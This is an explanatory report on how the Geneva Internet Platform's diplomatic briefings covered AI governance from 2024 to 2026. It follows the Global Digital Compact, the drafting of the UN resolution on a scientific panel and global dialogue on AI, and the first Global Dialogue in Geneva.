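| Date in 2024 | Title, shortened in places | AI in title | GDC in title |
|---|---|---|---|
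| 11 January | AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 | Yes | No |
| 8 February | Unpacking the AI Advisory Body's interim report | Yes | No |
| 9 April | Unpacking the GDC Zero Draft | No | Yes |
| 23 May | WSIS, GDC, AI governance updates | Yes | Yes |
| 4 July | AI tools and GDC in focus | Yes | Yes |
| 7 September | Global Digital Compact and UN Cybercrime Convention | No | Yes |
| 10 October | Global Digital Compact and Pact for the Future | No | Yes |
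| 5 December | The road to WSIS+20 high-level review | No | No |

AI appears in four titles, all by early July, and the Global Digital Compact appears in five. From the titles alone, it looks as if AI was prominent in the first half of the year and then disappeared.

But the compact was partly about AI. When UN member states adopted it in September 2024, they decided to set up an international scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. A briefing for diplomats on the compact's next steps that October would have had to cover both or leave out some of its most concrete decisions. In the notice for the July meeting, Diplo told diplomats that it had discussed both AI and the compact "during many of our past briefings". Only two earlier titles that year had included the compact, so the titles evidently leave out much of what the briefings covered.

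The briefing titles also miss some of the later discussion of the compact. December's title mentions only the WSIS+20 review, but according to the notice on eTrade for all, that review was required under the compact to identify how WSIS forums could help implement the compact. The titles don't show how long the experts spent on a subject or what they said about it. They are enough to show that AI had become a regular subject by 2024, but not that interest in it fell after July.

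The February meeting was the first known to cover only AI governance. A United Nations press release described the interim report's central proposal as a set of seven functions for international governance, including "horizon scanning for risks" and support for cooperation on data, computing capacity and talent. The Advisory Body also made recommendations on accountability and on giving all countries an equitable voice.

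HLAB-AI could only advise. Its final report, published on 19 September 2024, ended a year's work, according to Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). No known title from the Circle mentions that report. Three days after it was published, governments adopted the compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, and diplomats had more reason to study what their own governments had agreed than what an advisory body had recommended.

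### AI as a tool for diplomats and for the UN

For the July 2024 meeting, Diplo proposed to "leave aside policy discussions" and guide diplomats through AI tools it had built for tasks such as reporting and drafting. It also planned to discuss how AI was changing diplomatic services and international organisations. So only three of that year's titles are about AI as a policy subject.

For a small mission, the tools might have been more useful than another session on governance. One diplomat can't attend several meetings at once, but a decent automatic summary would at least show which were worth following up. Diplo also had practical experience to share from 2023, when its experts and AI tools together produced reports on 289 sessions of the Internet Governance Forum.

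Diplo was showing its own products, and the same year it launched courses called AI Apprenticeship and AI Prompting for Diplomats. It was open about whose tools they were, and there is nothing improper in this. But a demonstration by the maker doesn't show how the tools compare with others. The notice also doesn't cover what happens to a confidential draft when a diplomat pastes it into such a system, which a foreign ministry would want to know.

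In May 2025 the Circle considered AI as a means of reforming the UN. Two months earlier the Secretary-General had announced the UN80 Initiative to find efficiencies, review the tasks that member states had given the organisation and consider structural changes. The questions in the notice on Digital Watch were whether AI could help make the UN "stronger and more effective", and how to keep its use in line with principles such as impartiality and inclusivity. Member states have a practical interest in these questions. If the UN uses AI to summarise debates, for example, a small state will want to know whether the summary includes its statement.

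### The known meetings since 2024

Four meetings are known since the start of 2025, and three have AI in their titles. The exception is the December 2025 session on the outcome of the WSIS+20 review, whose notice on eTrade for all doesn't mention AI. The latest known meeting, in March 2026, was entirely about AI governance in Geneva. This list is almost certainly incomplete, so three out of four is weak evidence of a trend.

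AI became one of the Circle's main subjects but did not dominate its agendas. It appeared in seven of the 20 known meeting titles from January 2023 to March 2026. It was the only subject in two, the February 2024 meeting on the Advisory Body and the March 2026 meeting. Usually it shared the meeting with the compact, WSIS+20 or another UN process.

### The April 2025 briefing

The meeting of 16 April 2025 illustrates how the GIP covered a live negotiation. According to eTrade for all, half of it was about the WSIS+20 review, including the future of the Internet Governance Forum, and the other half was about the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

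Governments still had to settle who would sit on the panel, who would choose them and where the Dialogue would meet. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks in New York and released a zero draft, a first full text for negotiators to amend, on 19 March. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists a second reading on 11 April and a third on 24 April. A diplomat who heard something worrying at the Geneva briefing therefore had eight days to alert their capital or colleagues in New York before the next round.

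CADE, an EU-funded civil society project that Diplo coordinates, summarises the text in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The panel would have two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint a 20-person Expert Committee to define the research areas, set up working groups, appoint their chairs and oversee everything the panel produced. The General Assembly would elect a 40-person Advisory Committee to contribute to the work that the experts led. Each year the panel would publish a report on trends in AI research and present its findings to the Dialogue.

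The Dialogue would be an annual meeting open to all member states and other stakeholders, first in New York in September 2025 and then in Geneva in 2026. Two co-chairs would identify the topics and write a summary.

For a diplomat, the most important point was probably who would control the panel. Governments would elect the larger committee, but the Secretary-General would choose the smaller one, which would run the work. A government that feared a few rich countries would dominate the panel needed to worry mainly about the smaller committee's 20 seats.

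Geneva missions also needed to know that they would have another large conference to staff in 2026. In CADE's account, its only outcome would be a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. A small mission might reasonably have asked whether it could spare people for both this conference and the annual Internet Governance Forum, so it was useful to discuss the two negotiations together.

The draft changed a great deal over the next four months. The General Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August 2025, and its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) differ from the zero draft on nearly every point above:

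| | Zero draft, March 2025 | Final resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | An Expert Committee of 20 and an Advisory Committee of 40 | One panel of 40 |
| Choice of members | Secretary-General appoints the experts; General Assembly elects the advisers | Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call; General Assembly appoints them |
| First annual Dialogue | New York, September 2025 | Geneva, 2026, after a launch meeting in 2025 |
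| Second annual Dialogue | Geneva, 2026 | New York, 2027 |
| Support | A secretariat drawing on the UN's digital technology office, ITU and UNESCO | Secretariat support from existing resources across the UN |

Negotiators reached this text in stages. In May they merged the two committees but proposed a separate 20-member body to appoint the panel, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). In June they stated explicitly that the resolution covered only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). By August they had dropped the 20-member body.

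A July change was easier to miss, and it is the kind that diplomats need pointed out to them. The June draft had provided for consultations on a further resolution about AI governance. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the removal of this plan as the main substantive change. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead consult governments on "common understandings", a vaguer goal than a negotiated resolution. These understandings will feed into a review of the compact.

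Governments got more control over the panel than the zero draft would have given them. The General Assembly appoints every member from the Secretary-General's list, and no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its members can tell governments what the research shows but can't recommend policies.

A diplomat who relied on notes from April would have been wrong about the panel's structure and the location of the first Dialogue. The GIP's experts could only explain the text that existed then, and the draft kept changing. No known Circle meeting was devoted to the later drafts. The May session took place on the same day as a reading in New York, but its subject was UN reform. Diplomats could still follow the revisions by reading the summaries that Digital Watch and CADE published.

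### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Circle met in March 2026, less than four months before the Dialogue in Geneva. The notice on eTrade for all lists a map of the city's AI governance institutions and a look at "upcoming Geneva processes". It doesn't name the Dialogue, but Teleanu, the only listed expert, very likely discussed it.

Missions had good reason to want an overview, because the Dialogue, the WSIS Forum and the ITU's AI for Good summit all took place at one convention centre in the week of 6 July. In *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026), a briefing note for parliaments, the Inter-Parliamentary Union had called this the most significant concentration of international AI governance activity to date.

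The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the two-day Dialogue, which opened on 6 July. Digital Watch's *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva* lists four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, gaps between countries in access and skills, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, wanted the process to include more than governments, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

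A less favorable account on CCR Voices (2026) described the Dialogue as "full of speeches" calling for things such as community involvement and transparency. The writer saw more cooperation at the WSIS Forum that week. This is one person's view, but it fits the format, because governments that meet for two days without negotiating a text will mostly give speeches. The harder work may come when the co-chairs have to find those common understandings at the second Dialogue, which Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* dates to May 2027.

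### Extreme risks

None of the known agendas mentions extreme risks from AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems or using them to kill on a large scale. Some of the listed subjects, such as the Advisory Body's "horizon scanning for risks" and the scientific panel's assessments, could include these dangers. DiploFoundation's report for 2024 gives "AI safety" as an example of the subjects of the GIP's technical and policy briefings, but it lists those briefings separately from the Circle's meetings and gives no dates or details.

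The GIP did cover the subject in its separate newsletter. Digital Watch's *October 2025 in retrospect* (2025) reports on California's SB 53, a law that requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety protocols and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The same issue has one sentence on the Superintelligence Statement, which it describes as urging "careful oversight and governance of advanced AI systems". This is much too mild and leaves out the statement's main demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

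The UN texts partly explain the gap in the agendas. In the August 2025 resolution, governments referred to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to human oversight. They did not mention catastrophe, and they excluded military uses. An expert explaining that negotiation therefore had little reason to discuss human extinction.

But the Circle has also covered topics outside negotiations, such as genome editing and neurotechnology in 2023, and it could have covered extreme risks from AI too. By July 2026 safety was one of the Dialogue's four themes. People use "safety" for anything from the reliability of a chatbot to the survival of humanity, so a diplomat new to the subject would have needed to know which meaning a speaker intended.
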